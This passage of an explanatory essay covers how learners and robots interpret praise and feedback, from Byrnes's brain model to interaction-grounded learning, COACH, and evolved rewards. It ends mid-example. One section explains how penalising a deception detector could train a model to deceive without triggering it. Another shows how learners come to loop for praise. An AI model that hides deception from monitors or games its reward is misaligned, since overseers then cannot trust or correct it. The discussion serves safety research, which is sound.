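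The fixed circuits must also register what the other person feels, and Byrnes's explanation makes use of the learner's own feelings. Suppose you meet Zoe:

1. Throughout your life, whenever you have paid attention to your own body, a predictor has learned which patterns in your cortex go with actual pleasure.
2. Zoe turns towards you. The person signal comes on and draws your attention to her, and for a fraction of a second away from your own body.
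3. Your concepts of feelings are now free of your own sensations and settle on whatever fits Zoe. If she is smiling at your work, they settle on "pleased".
4. The predictor outputs pleasure, as it would if the pleasure were yours. Because the person signal is on, the fixed circuits treat the output as Zoe's pleasure.

The predictor does not learn during steps 2 to 4. If it did, it would start to unlearn the connection, because the concept "pleased" occurs in those steps without any pleasure in your own body.

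Two further settings turn Zoe's pleasure into your reward. A friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign, so that a friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad. Arousal, the momentary jump in alertness when you notice someone, determines the size. Byrnes draws circuits and gives no equation, but the core of his proposal amounts to something like this, as long as the person signal is on:

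reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × the other person's apparent pleasure

Some made-up numbers show how it works.

| What happens | Arousal | Friend (+) or enemy (−) | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your boss says "nice work" and means it | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.36 |
| Your neighbour says it and means it | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.08 |
| Your boss says it sarcastically | 0.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
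| A rival looks pleased | 0.9 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.36 |

Byrnes thinks the same circuit that makes people enjoy seeing their friends happy also makes them want their friends to be happy with them. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. You therefore get most of this reward when people feel good while thinking about you, and you learn to want that.

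The balance between the two motives should then depend on what sets the circuit off. If someone hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact, the circuit will mostly reward being liked. Byrnes predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, though he has not checked this.

Arousal also affects whose praise matters. Byrnes used to think we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them, which would explain why a boss's approval matters even to someone who likes the boss only mildly. His nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him, which fits both views. Researchers could test which is right by comparing praise from an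 intimidating person whom nobody admires with praise from an admired person who has no power over the listener.

In this account, the words "nice work" produce reward only by changing what the listener believes about the speaker's feelings, so a listener who recognises sarcasm does not need a separate rule for it. The account would also explain why the student in Britain can enjoy "not bad" as soon as somebody explains the phrase. Learning what it means changes the student's beliefs without requiring any change in the interpreter that reads them.

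### A compliment understood an hour late

Byrnes's model can explain how the late compliment produces a reward. When you realise what your colleague meant, thinking about her switches on the person signal, even though she has gone home. Your concepts of feelings then represent her as having been pleased with you. The pleasure predictor responds, and because she is a friend whose opinion matters, the fixed circuits produce a reward. According to Byrnes, rewards attach to whatever the learner was thinking about just beforehand. Here that probably includes the work she praised, so the delay interferes less with learning than it would in a robot that can learn only from what it did in the last few seconds.

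*Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why this kind of generalisation has to happen before the reward signal. Evolution can build a crude detector for a big spider in view, but not for one you merely know is behind you, because that knowledge exists only as unlabelled patterns in the cortex. If the reward function responded only to visible spiders, you would learn to deal with them by closing your eyes, and your fear of hidden ones would fade, just as the robot stops valuing a thumbs-up that earns no reward.

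However, if a predictor inside the reward function responds to the thought of a spider, the hidden spider produces an actual negative reward, perhaps −0.6. The value function learns from this reward, and the value settles at −0.6.

The predictor must not unlearn its response to hidden spiders either. While the hardwired circuit defers to the predictor, the predictor's output is its own training target, so merely thinking about the same spider produces no error to learn from. Byrnes also suggests that this kind of predictor learns only while you are paying attention to what is in front of you. When your eyes are closed or your mind is elsewhere, it still produces outputs but does not change. This would also explain why you don't learn to fear Taylor Swift if a spider appears while you are daydreaming about her, because your attention jumps to the spider first.

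This may be the most useful part of the model for an engineer. An interpreter can respond in many situations but learn only in those where a fixed detector provides reliable evidence. For example, the robot could interpret its owner's text messages all day but update its interpreter only when it can see the owner's face and hear their voice.

### How well the model holds up

Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain, the person detectors and the short-term predictors. He is less sure about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he calls the approval circuit speculative and oversimplified at best. He does not know which cells carry the person signal or the friend-or-enemy setting, but he guesses that both are in the hypothalamus. He proposes finding the person signal by locating a face detector in the brainstem, then tracing its connections and studying each target in turn.

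Outside support for Byrnes's model mainly concerns the broad picture. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his division of the brain a "remarkable synthesis", but its author already held a similar view, having argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. Animal studies don't settle the matter either. Byrnes cites a study by Bartal and colleagues (2014), which found that rats free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain this kind of helpfulness, in which happy rats make a particular squeak that other rats find rewarding.

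Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments would help much, because he could explain almost any result. For example, if speakers who look at their audience's eyes have more stage fright, eye contact may cause the fear, and if they have less, frightened speakers may be avoiding eye contact. His warning about such experiments is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the theory, because neither result would be evidence for a theory that fits both.

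Attempts to make praise reinforcing offer a somewhat sharper test. Under Byrnes's model, a therapist who hands out food should come to seem more important and more like a friend, which should make the therapist's approval rewarding. Yet pairing praise with free food had no appreciable effect on three of the four people in the first study by Dozier and colleagues. Byrnes could say that these people did not attend to the therapist's feelings, or could not read them. Where praise did come to work, the model implies that the therapist had become important to the person. A new compliment from the same therapist should then work at once, and the old phrases should work less well from a stranger. If the phrases themselves had become rewarding, the results should be reversed.

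#### The friend-or-enemy setting

Byrnes suggests that people come to seem like friends partly because good things happen around them. This makes the friend-or-enemy setting look circular. If a friend's approval is a good thing, friendship makes approval rewarding, and approval strengthens the friendship. He replies that the process can start from something non-social, such as a person giving you food when you are hungry. He also expects several other circuits to affect the setting, though he says he is "a bit hazy" about how the brain calculates it.

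The reply answers the logical objection, because the process starts from something outside itself, but it doesn't show that the process stays under control. A flatterer who begins by buying someone lunch could become a friend, and each compliment would then make the next one more rewarding. Whether this levels off depends on how strongly each compliment affects the next, and Byrnes gives no numbers for that.

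An engineer could avoid the issue by fixing the setting permanently at "friend", an option Byrnes considers for AI. This would rule out spite. But the robot reads other people's feelings through its own, so if it has never had anything like anger, it may not recognise its owner's anger and could mistake an angry "nice work" for a sincere one. Byrnes therefore suspects that a robot might need a little of every major human emotion, perhaps only during training.

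#### Concepts that change

The predictors also depend on concepts that keep changing as the learner learns. Byrnes's account of how geese recognise their mothers shows why this is a problem. A gosling follows the first suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes proposes that a crude visual detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, and that the predictor then permanently stops learning. A reader pointed out that the rest of the gosling's brain keeps learning. If the patterns that represent its mother change, the frozen predictor will gradually stop recognising her.

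Byrnes agreed that this could happen and saw no direct solution, because after the first day nothing independent shows which object is the mother. The predictor could train itself, for example by treating predictions with 95% confidence as certain, but he thought this might also lead it to respond to meaningless patterns. He suggested that an older goose might switch to another mechanism, such as staying close to familiar geese.

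The human person signal is safer because its predictor can learn whenever a real person is present. But the detectors can correct only for what they pick up. They can confirm that a colleague is in the room, but not that her email was meant kindly. An interpreter used for years on emails therefore depends on its concept of kindness meaning the same thing on a screen as in person.

#### Imagined approval

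If a thought can produce a reward, people should be able to reward themselves by imagining approval. Byrnes thinks they do this constantly, and would not be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day. In his view, this is much of what we call pride. When someone he respects compliments one of his essays, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he suspects that as he reads he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

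This doesn't corrupt the person predictor, which doesn't learn while the other person is absent. But the value function does learn that imagining approval is rewarding. Byrnes says that imagined approval gives only a faint echo of real approval, which would leave people with a reason to seek the real thing. He doesn't explain what keeps the echo faint. A designer who copied this part of the brain would have to build in some limit, or the robot might imagine a delighted owner instead of folding shirts.

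### Training on a readout of the learner's thoughts

A reward that depends on the learner's thoughts raises another problem, which AI safety researchers know from language models. Suppose engineers build a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and penalise the model whenever the detector responds. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that this trains the model partly to have fewer deceptive thoughts and partly to have ones that are harder to detect. The model could then still deceive the engineers without triggering the detector.

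In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Byrnes agrees that such training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. But in his model of the brain, reward depends on the same kind of readout, in this case of whether the learner believes that somebody is pleased. He thinks the brain avoids the most direct form of the problem by storing beliefs and desires in different places and updating them in different ways.

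In a simplified model, b is a list of numbers that represents the learner's current thought, and w is a list of weights that represents its desires. The learner scores the thought by multiplying each number in b by the matching weight in w and adding the results. A readout of the thought, R(b), helps set the reward. In a typical language model, training adjusts a single set of parameters that shapes both what the model represents and what it does. Training for a higher R(b) can therefore change b directly, including in ways that make the readout inaccurate. In Byrnes's version of the brain, reward changes only w. Errors in predicting the world change b, and those errors don't depend on whether a belief is pleasant.

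Suppose the robot believes its owner is annoyed, and the readout converts that belief into a reward of −1. If the robot is a single network, training on this reward might teach it to represent annoyance in a form the readout misses. If its beliefs are instead trained separately, only to predict what the owner will do next, it keeps representing annoyance in the same form because doing so helps it predict. Byrnes says "the loop doesn't close" in this case, because the penalty changes what the robot wants to do but not how it represents annoyance.

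A week later he added a correction. A learner may already be able to think of two plans for deceiving people, only one of which sets off the detector. Reward does not create the undetected plan, but if the learner happens to try it and escapes the penalty, it will choose that plan more often. It could also reach the plan gradually, if each step towards it earned a little more reward. Separating beliefs from desires therefore stops training from directly rewriting thoughts to fool the readout, but a learner can still discover thoughts that the readout misses.

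One reader wondered whether the human readout works because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful. Byrnes replied that the picture can stay accurate while its connection to reward weakens. He thinks this happens to some autistic adults who find the innate reaction to other people overwhelming and learn early in life to avoid triggering it. They may understand that someone is angry without having the immediate reaction others have. He offers no experiment to support this interpretation, but it shows why testing the robot's beliefs would not be enough, because the robot might correctly report that its owner is annoyed and still receive no penalty.

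To copy the separation, engineers would first have to create it. One reader suggested gradient routing, a method that confines a training signal to chosen parts of a network, so that rewards based on the readout would change only the desires. The reader also noted that nobody knows whether language models have separate parameters for desires, or how to add them without making the models less capable.

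## Learning what a feedback signal means when nobody labels it

In Byrnes's model, fixed detectors signal when the brain's predictions about a face or a voice were right. A robot without such detectors may have to work out what its owner's reactions mean while it is still learning what the owner wants. Solving either problem would make the other easy. For example, a robot that already knew which shirts were well folded could learn which remarks are praise by noting what its owner says about those shirts, and it could learn how to fold if it already knew which remarks were praise. The robot can sometimes solve both problems together, because only some combinations of task and meaning fit everything it has heard.

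### Three actions and two unknown sounds

Suppose a learner can take action A, B or C and knows that exactly one of them is correct. After each action, a teacher makes one of two sounds, blip or blop. One means "good" and the other means "bad", but the learner doesn't know which, and the teacher makes the wrong sound 10% of the time. The learner tries A, B and C once each and hears blip, blop, blop.

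Six combinations of task and meaning are possible. The learner calculates the likelihood of each one by multiplying together 0.9 for every sound that fits it and 0.1 for every sound that would have to be a mistake.

| Correct action | Blip means | Mistakes needed | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0 | 0.729 | 80.1% |
| A | bad | 3 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| B | good | 2 | 0.009 | 1.0% |
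| B | bad | 1 | 0.081 | 8.9% |
| C | good | 2 | 0.009 | 1.0% |
| C | bad | 1 | 0.081 | 8.9% |

The likelihoods add up to 0.910. If all six combinations were equally probable beforehand, the probability that A is correct and blip means good is now 0.729/0.910, or about 80%. A second round with the same sounds would raise it to about 98%. The learner never receives a label, or food like that which followed Skinner's clicks.

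Without action C, the learner tries only A and B, and hears blip after A and blop after B. "A is correct and blip means good" and "B is correct and blip means bad" both have a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These two readings predict the same sound after every action, so the learner can't tell them apart however much it practices.

A learner choosing among three actions knows that more of them are wrong than right, so it can infer without labels that the rarer sound is probably the good one. This doesn't work with two actions, because good and bad results are then equally common.

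The learner also has to be right about the structure of the task. Suppose A is the only wrong action and blop means "good". A teacher who makes no mistakes will again say blip, blop, blop. A learner that expects a single correct action will wrongly settle on A, and more practice will make it more certain.

*Robot learning simultaneously a task and how to interpret human instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013) applied joint inference to a robot that receives spoken instructions. As Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) explain in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, the robot starts with a set of possible tasks and meanings, then looks for the task and meanings that agree best with each other and with the signals received so far.

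Real signals rarely come as two clean sounds. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, wanted people to be able to control a device, such as a brain-computer interface, without calibrating it first. For each possible task, the machine can label every past signal with the meaning it would have if that were the task. If the task is the right one, the signals labelled "good" should resemble one another, as should those labelled "bad", but if it is wrong, each group will contain a mix of both kinds.

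### Interaction-grounded learning

Listing every possible task is impractical when a learner faces thousands of different situations. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a policy, which chooses actions, together with a *reward decoder*, which learns to score each piece of feedback between 0 and 1. If training only maximised the average score, the decoder could reach the highest possible average by giving everything a 1. The method therefore maximises how much better the policy scores than random behaviour.

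Let v be the fraction of the time that the policy succeeds, and b the fraction for random actions. Let g be the decoder's average score for feedback that follows a success, and h its average score for feedback that follows a failure. The policy's average score is vg + (1 − v)h, and the average for random actions is bg + (1 − b)h. Subtracting one from the other gives

(v − b) × (g − h)

This product is positive when the policy is good and the decoder is right, but also when the policy is bad and the decoder is reversed, because both factors are then negative. When one action in ten is correct, a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the worst policy with a reversed decoder scores (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With three actions, the scores are 0.67 and 0.33. With two actions, both are 0.5, the same tie as before.

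To test the method, the researchers showed a learner pictures of handwritten digits and had it guess each digit. The feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1 if the guess was correct and a handwritten 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, the learner recognised 82.2% of digits. A learner that received the true reward reached 85.6%, and one that saw the right answers reached 90.6%.

Xie and colleagues prove that sorting feedback into groups and then deciding which group is praise can fail. They imagine ten teachers. The first shows a picture of a zero after a correct guess and of any other digit after a wrong one. The second does the same with a one, and so on. A learner guessing at random is right a tenth of the time, so every digit appears equally often with every teacher. The learner therefore cannot tell from the pictures alone which digit means success, and has to examine which guess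 each picture followed.

#### When feedback depends on more than success

The derivation above assumes that the teacher reacts the same way to every success, whatever the learner did to achieve it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. A person thinks of 7, 8 or 9, and a computer displays its guess. The person's brain activity then reflects both the number on the screen and the person's judgement of whether it is right.

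Their method handles each displayed number separately. It trains one predictor of success on the brain activity before the guess and another on the activity afterwards. The two should agree on real trials and disagree when the method swaps in the feedback from a different trial. This sorts the trials into successes and failures but doesn't show which are which, because the same feedback would fit equally well if every success were a failure and every failure a success. The method resolves this by using behaviour of known quality. Random guesses among three numbers are usually wrong, so if the decoder scores them as mostly right, the method reverses its labels.

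In simulations based on real brain scans, the new method guessed 89%, 77% and 64% of numbers correctly at noise levels of 1%, 5% and 10%. The 2021 method stayed at about 33%, which is chance. On 271 other classification problems, the new method fell further behind a learner that received the true reward, with 36% accuracy against 58%. The 2021 method reached 16%, less than the 25% a learner could get by always giving the same answer. On the 83 problems with the most data, the new method reached 50% accuracy.

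*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) enforces the assumption that feedback depends only on the reward, by looking for a decoder whose output leaves as little connection as possible between the feedback and the learner's situation and action. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) relaxes the assumption so that different users can react differently to the same result. Its method infers which action probably caused the feedback. Suppose a learner picks among A, B and C at random and only A is correct. If the teacher makes no mistakes, praise means the action was A, while criticism leaves B and C equally likely. Praise is therefore the reaction that narrows down the action more, however a particular user expresses it.

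*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to tasks with several steps and feedback only at the end. In a simulated test, the feedback was reversed in 30% of episodes. The learner could see each episode's type, but nobody told it that one type had reversed feedback. Its average reward still approached 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729. On restaurant and film bookings, where it had to ask a clarifying question and then book, it reached 0.95 out of 1. Similarly, a robot that can see when guests are visiting could learn that its owner's "nice work" is sarcastic during those visits but sincere on most other days.

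The designer still has to supply some facts. The method requires that in most situations, actions fail more often than they succeed on average, and the designer must know by roughly how much. In others, every action is equally good or bad, as when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know". The method can't learn the value of reaching these situations from feedback, so the designer has to set it, perhaps at zero. Learning may also be slow. The method guarantees that the total reward lost over T episodes grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so cutting the guaranteed limit on average loss per episode to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many episodes.

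### Using signals the learner already understands

A learner that understands one kind of feedback can use it to interpret another. Najar and colleagues built a robot that treats gestures such as pointing left as instructions, but has to learn what each one means. The robot also has a reward function, or a teacher who marks its actions as right or wrong, and the meaning of right and wrong is fixed. If turning left works out well in several places where the teacher made the same gesture, the robot learns that the gesture probably means "turn left". It can then follow the gesture in places it has never visited. This sped up learning and reduced the teaching needed, both in simulated sorting and maze tasks and on a real robot.

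Such fixed meanings are common. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) note that in most systems that take advice, the designer decides beforehand how to represent it.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used key presses to learn what facial expressions mean as feedback. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of the video game Mario, pressing keys to reward or punish it while a camera recorded their faces. During these sessions, the program learned only from the key presses. The researchers later trained a network on data from 498 visitors to predict the key presses from the faces. The network was more accurate for people who had been told that their expressions would count, probably because those people exaggerated their expressions.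 In a simulation, a program could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

People press keys often at first and rarely later, but they may keep smiling and frowning, so their faces could be useful. The design resembles Byrnes's predictors, with key presses replacing the fixed detector. It has the same risk because nothing corrects the network once people stop pressing keys.

Language carries more information than a key press. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game. One person, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, while the other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent messages. Evaluations such as "good job" appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "I think yellow is bad" in 34%, and comments on what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers mostly described at first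 and evaluated more as the learner improved.

The researchers then built programs to learn from such messages. One type uses a standard tool to score how positive a message is, then identifies what the message is about. It applies "Good job" to everything the robot has just collected, so if the robot collected pink squares and yellow circles, the program raises its estimate of both. "I think yellow is bad" lowers only its estimate of yellow. When new human teachers used the programs, all of them learned, and the best did almost as well as human players, who had the advantage of seeing their score.

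A large language model can interpret replies without any such scoring tool. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people describe abstract shapes to a model, which had to select the right ones. After each round of games, a copy of the original model, with no further training, read the conversations and judged whether each reply was positive. The researchers then trained the playing model on the moves that had received positive replies. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, brought back in the last round, still won only 33% of games, so people getting better at giving instructions probably explains little of the gain.

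The copy could judge the replies even though it was bad at the game, because remarks like "great!" and "not again" mean much the same in any task. More than 90% of the replies it counted as positive were positive or neutral. The researchers kept this copy fixed because further training on so little data might have damaged its general knowledge of language. They also wrote some of the interpretation into its instructions, listing words such as "no" and "undo" as typical of negative feedback and telling it to lean towards negative when a reply sounded neutral.

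### What does praise measure?

A robot that knows "nice work" is positive still has to decide what the remark measures. Suppose there are three ways to fold a shirt, worth 0, 5 and 10 points to the owner, and the robot uses the 5-point one.

- If feedback is a *reward*, the robot should get +5, and it should try to collect as many points as possible over time.
- If feedback is a *comment on the action*, the owner should say "wrong", because the robot did not use the best method.
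- If feedback is a *judgement relative to current skill*, the answer depends on what the robot usually does. The middle method earns +5 from a robot that normally uses the worst one and −5 from a robot that normally uses the best.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER method learns to predict how a teacher would rate each action in each situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating, regardless of what might follow. This works if feedback is a comment on the action and the teacher's rating doesn't change as the learner improves.

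MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner behaved before. Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal, which it was supposed to reach quickly without stepping on certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the passable route. On a scale from −50 to +50, participants rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

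The researchers therefore proposed COACH, which treats feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Praise should then fade once the learner always does the right thing, because the advantage is zero. TAMER can treat the fading praise as a lower rating of the action and unlearn it. COACH uses feedback to adjust the policy directly, and the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, while people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so praise arrived about 6 to 24 decisions late. COACH corrects for this delay by crediting feedback to earlier actions.

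The dog experiment only partly supports COACH. A dog whose behaviour stayed passable should have an advantage of about zero, yet it received feedback of −18.3. People may judge an action against the behaviour they want but be more lenient with a learner that is improving.

### How learners end up looping for praise

Treating comments as rewards can make a learner go round in circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a door by following a path around a garden. Most people praised steps along the path and scolded steps into the garden. They also tended to praise a dog for leaving the garden, even if it ended up back at the start.

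Suppose every praised step earns +0.5 and every scolded step −0.5. Walking the path home takes six steps, earns 3 points and ends the task. A dog could instead take three steps along the path, two scolded steps through the garden and one praised step back to the start. That loop earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, and the dog can repeat it forever.

Whether the dog does so depends on how much it values later rewards. If a reward counts 10% less with each step of delay, going home is worth 2.34 points and endless circling 2.04, so the dog goes home. If it counts only 5% less, going home is worth 2.65 points and circling 3.69, so the dog keeps circling.

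The real feedback was even more generous, averaging +1.20 for the loop, with a positive total from 36 of the 39 people. Seventeen praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the comment reading predicts. Another 17 praised dogs for being on the path even when they were walking away from the door, so a dog could earn points by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that would suit a dog trying to maximise its reward. Yet people did think dogs care about future praise, since 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises.

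In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days and gave less praise as it improved. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. Reducing praise over time therefore makes loops less attractive but does not remove them.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, traced such loops to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. They found that learners in tasks that end at a goal have to discount future human reward heavily. TAMER discounts the most, counting only the next piece of feedback, so the learner can't plan and the teacher has to guide it through every step. Knox and Stone (2014) later found that making the task continue after the goal reduced the problem, and in some cases solved it, because reaching the goal no longer ends the praise. Learners could then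 take distant rewards into account.

Some algorithms work under more than one interpretation of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proves that a modified COACH converges whether feedback is a reward, a comment or an advantage. The original COACH can settle on a worse policy because it ignores discounting. However, the proof for comments sums an infinite series of 1s for correct actions, which fits a task that never ends. If the task ended at the door, and each correct step earned 1 and each wrong step 0, the dog could still earn more by circling than by going home.

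### What each method takes for granted

Each of these methods learns part of what feedback means by assuming that something else is fixed. The examples below show how each assumption could fail in an ordinary household.

| Method | What stays fixed | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inference from a list of tasks | The right task is on the list, and the teacher is consistent | The owner wants a fold that is not on the list |
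| Interaction-grounded learning, 2021 | Random actions usually fail, and reactions depend only on success | The owner cheers for shirts but only nods for socks |
| Interaction-grounded learning, 2026 | Most actions fail, and the learner can see whatever changes the meaning of feedback | The owner is sarcastic after a bad day at work |
| Unlabelled gestures | The robot understands right and wrong, and knows which gestures are instructions | The owner waves to a neighbour |
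| Faces | Key presses show what people think | Children press keys for fun |
| Scoring how positive a message is | The scoring tool is right | The tool scores "not bad" as criticism |
| A language model reading replies | The original model's understanding of conversation | The family uses "nice work" as a joke |
| TAMER | Ratings do not depend on the learner's skill | The owner stops praising what has become routine |
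| COACH | Feedback compares an action with current behaviour | A visitor judges the robot by professional standards |

The learner that confidently chose the one wrong action shows that feedback alone often can't expose a false assumption. A designer can test whether a robot has reversed the meaning of feedback by having it do something certainly bad, such as dropping a clean shirt on the floor, and checking how it interprets the owner's reaction. If it scores the reaction as praise, something is wrong with the interpreter. But the test works only because the designer has already decided that dropping the shirt is bad.

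## Letting a slower process train the reward function

A designer can decide that dropping a clean shirt is bad, but nobody could make such decisions for every shirt, remark and gesture. With an outer loop, the designer only has to decide what counts as a good lifetime for a learner, and the loop keeps or adjusts reward functions by that measure. If Byrnes is right about the brain's fixed circuits, evolution produced them this way.

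### Choosing a reward function by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. It involves a learner, a set of reward functions the learner could have, a range of environments it might live in, and a fitness function F that scores a complete life history. Let h be the history that the learner produces when it learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment. The optimal reward function is then

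r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

To estimate the average for one r, a computer starts the learner with no knowledge, runs a whole lifetime, calculates F and repeats this in other environments. The learner receives only r, not F.

In their first simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

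| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | +1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | +0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gains 0.04 per step by not being thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents that got too much reward for drinking did not eat often enough.

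The best r differs from F because the agent has limited time to learn. With unlimited experience, an agent rewarded only for eating would also learn to fetch water, since its learning method eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward. But it would need many small updates to link drinking to the food that comes later, whereas a reward for drinking is immediate. The small negative numbers probably help too, because they make actions the agent has tried look worse than ones it hasn't, so it explores. Asterisk makes a similar point about animals, which can't learn from survival and reproduction because these come too late, so evolution supplies intermediate rewards for things like warmth and play.

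A second simulation produced something like curiosity. Food was hidden in boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing. Agents with this reward function practised opening boxes before there was any food, so they could eat as soon as it appeared.

Praise may have played the same role in human evolution as water does on the grid. Praise doesn't feed anyone, but someone who enjoys it can learn which behaviour keeps allies without first losing them. The simulations show only that selection can produce such a reward, and they contain no social behaviour.

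They also suggest how to divide the work in a robot. The reward function captured what was the same in every environment, that water helps, while the value function learned where the water was. An outer loop that tests robots in many homes could find that a warm tone usually means approval. It could not find what "nice work" means in one family, so the interpreter would need some way to learn that after the robot is delivered.

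### An inherited sense of good and bad

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated evolution without an explicit fitness score, as in nature. Agents lived in a world of plants, carnivores and sheltering trees, and only those that found food and avoided being eaten could reproduce. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored the agent's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose movements and learned from changes in the evaluation. For example, if an agent's evaluation rose from 0.3 in the open to 0.6 in a tree, the agent became more likely to climb trees. Its offspring inherited slightly altered copies of the evaluation network and of the action network's starting weights, but not what the parent had learned.

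Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive longer than either did alone, but they reported no statistical tests and left out details needed to repeat the work. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps.

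| Agents | Average steps until the population died out |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together did best again, but learning alone was only 6% behind, even though selection had not shaped those agents' evaluation networks. Evolution alone did worse than random movement. Selection may have had too little time to improve the networks within the 2,000-step limit. When the researchers replaced the networks with short lists of rules, learning alone lasted 1,149 steps, longer than learning and evolution together had lasted with neural networks.

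Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman made the evaluation task fairly easy by giving the evaluation network the agent's health and energy as inputs. A reward interpreter has no such input for how the owner feels. Batali and Grundy made the task harder by simulating worlds with 16 numbered states and giving the agents no information about which features of a state affected fitness. In one world, fitness depended on how many 1s the state's number had in binary. In some worlds, evolution still produced fairly accurate evaluations. The evaluations also contained systematic errors that often made the agents behave better, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn.

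Good inborn behaviour can also hide a bad evaluation network. An agent that instinctively runs from carnivores may survive even if its evaluation network scores them as good, so there is little selection against the mistake. The mistake matters later, once learning has weakened the instinct or the carnivores look different. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far past their original time limit, and it eventually died out. Good behaviour when a system is delivered is therefore weak evidence that its interpreter is right.

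### Calculating which way to change the reward

Selection shows which reward function did better, but not why. If the reward function and the learner are both differentiable, as neural networks are, engineers can calculate how a small change to the reward would have changed the result. This derivative is called a *meta-gradient*. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general method, in which one loss trains the policy, another scores the updated policy on separate data, and the chain rule links that score to a setting that shaped the update.

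In this example, the setting is s, the score that the household robot's interpreter gives to a sarcastic "nice work". It is wrongly set to +1, the same score as for sincere praise. The robot folds shirts inside out with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the policy's only parameter and starts at 0, so p starts at 50%. The owner says "nice work" sarcastically about inside-out shirts and sincerely about the rest.

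1. *Update the policy with the learned reward.* The average reward is ps + (1 − p). Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(s − 1), or 0.25(s − 1) at the start. With a learning rate of 1, the new θ is 0.25(s − 1). Since s is 1, θ stays at 0 and the robot learns nothing.
2. *Measure the result on the outer objective.* Let this be the share of shirts the owner can wear without refolding them, which is 1 − p, or 50%.
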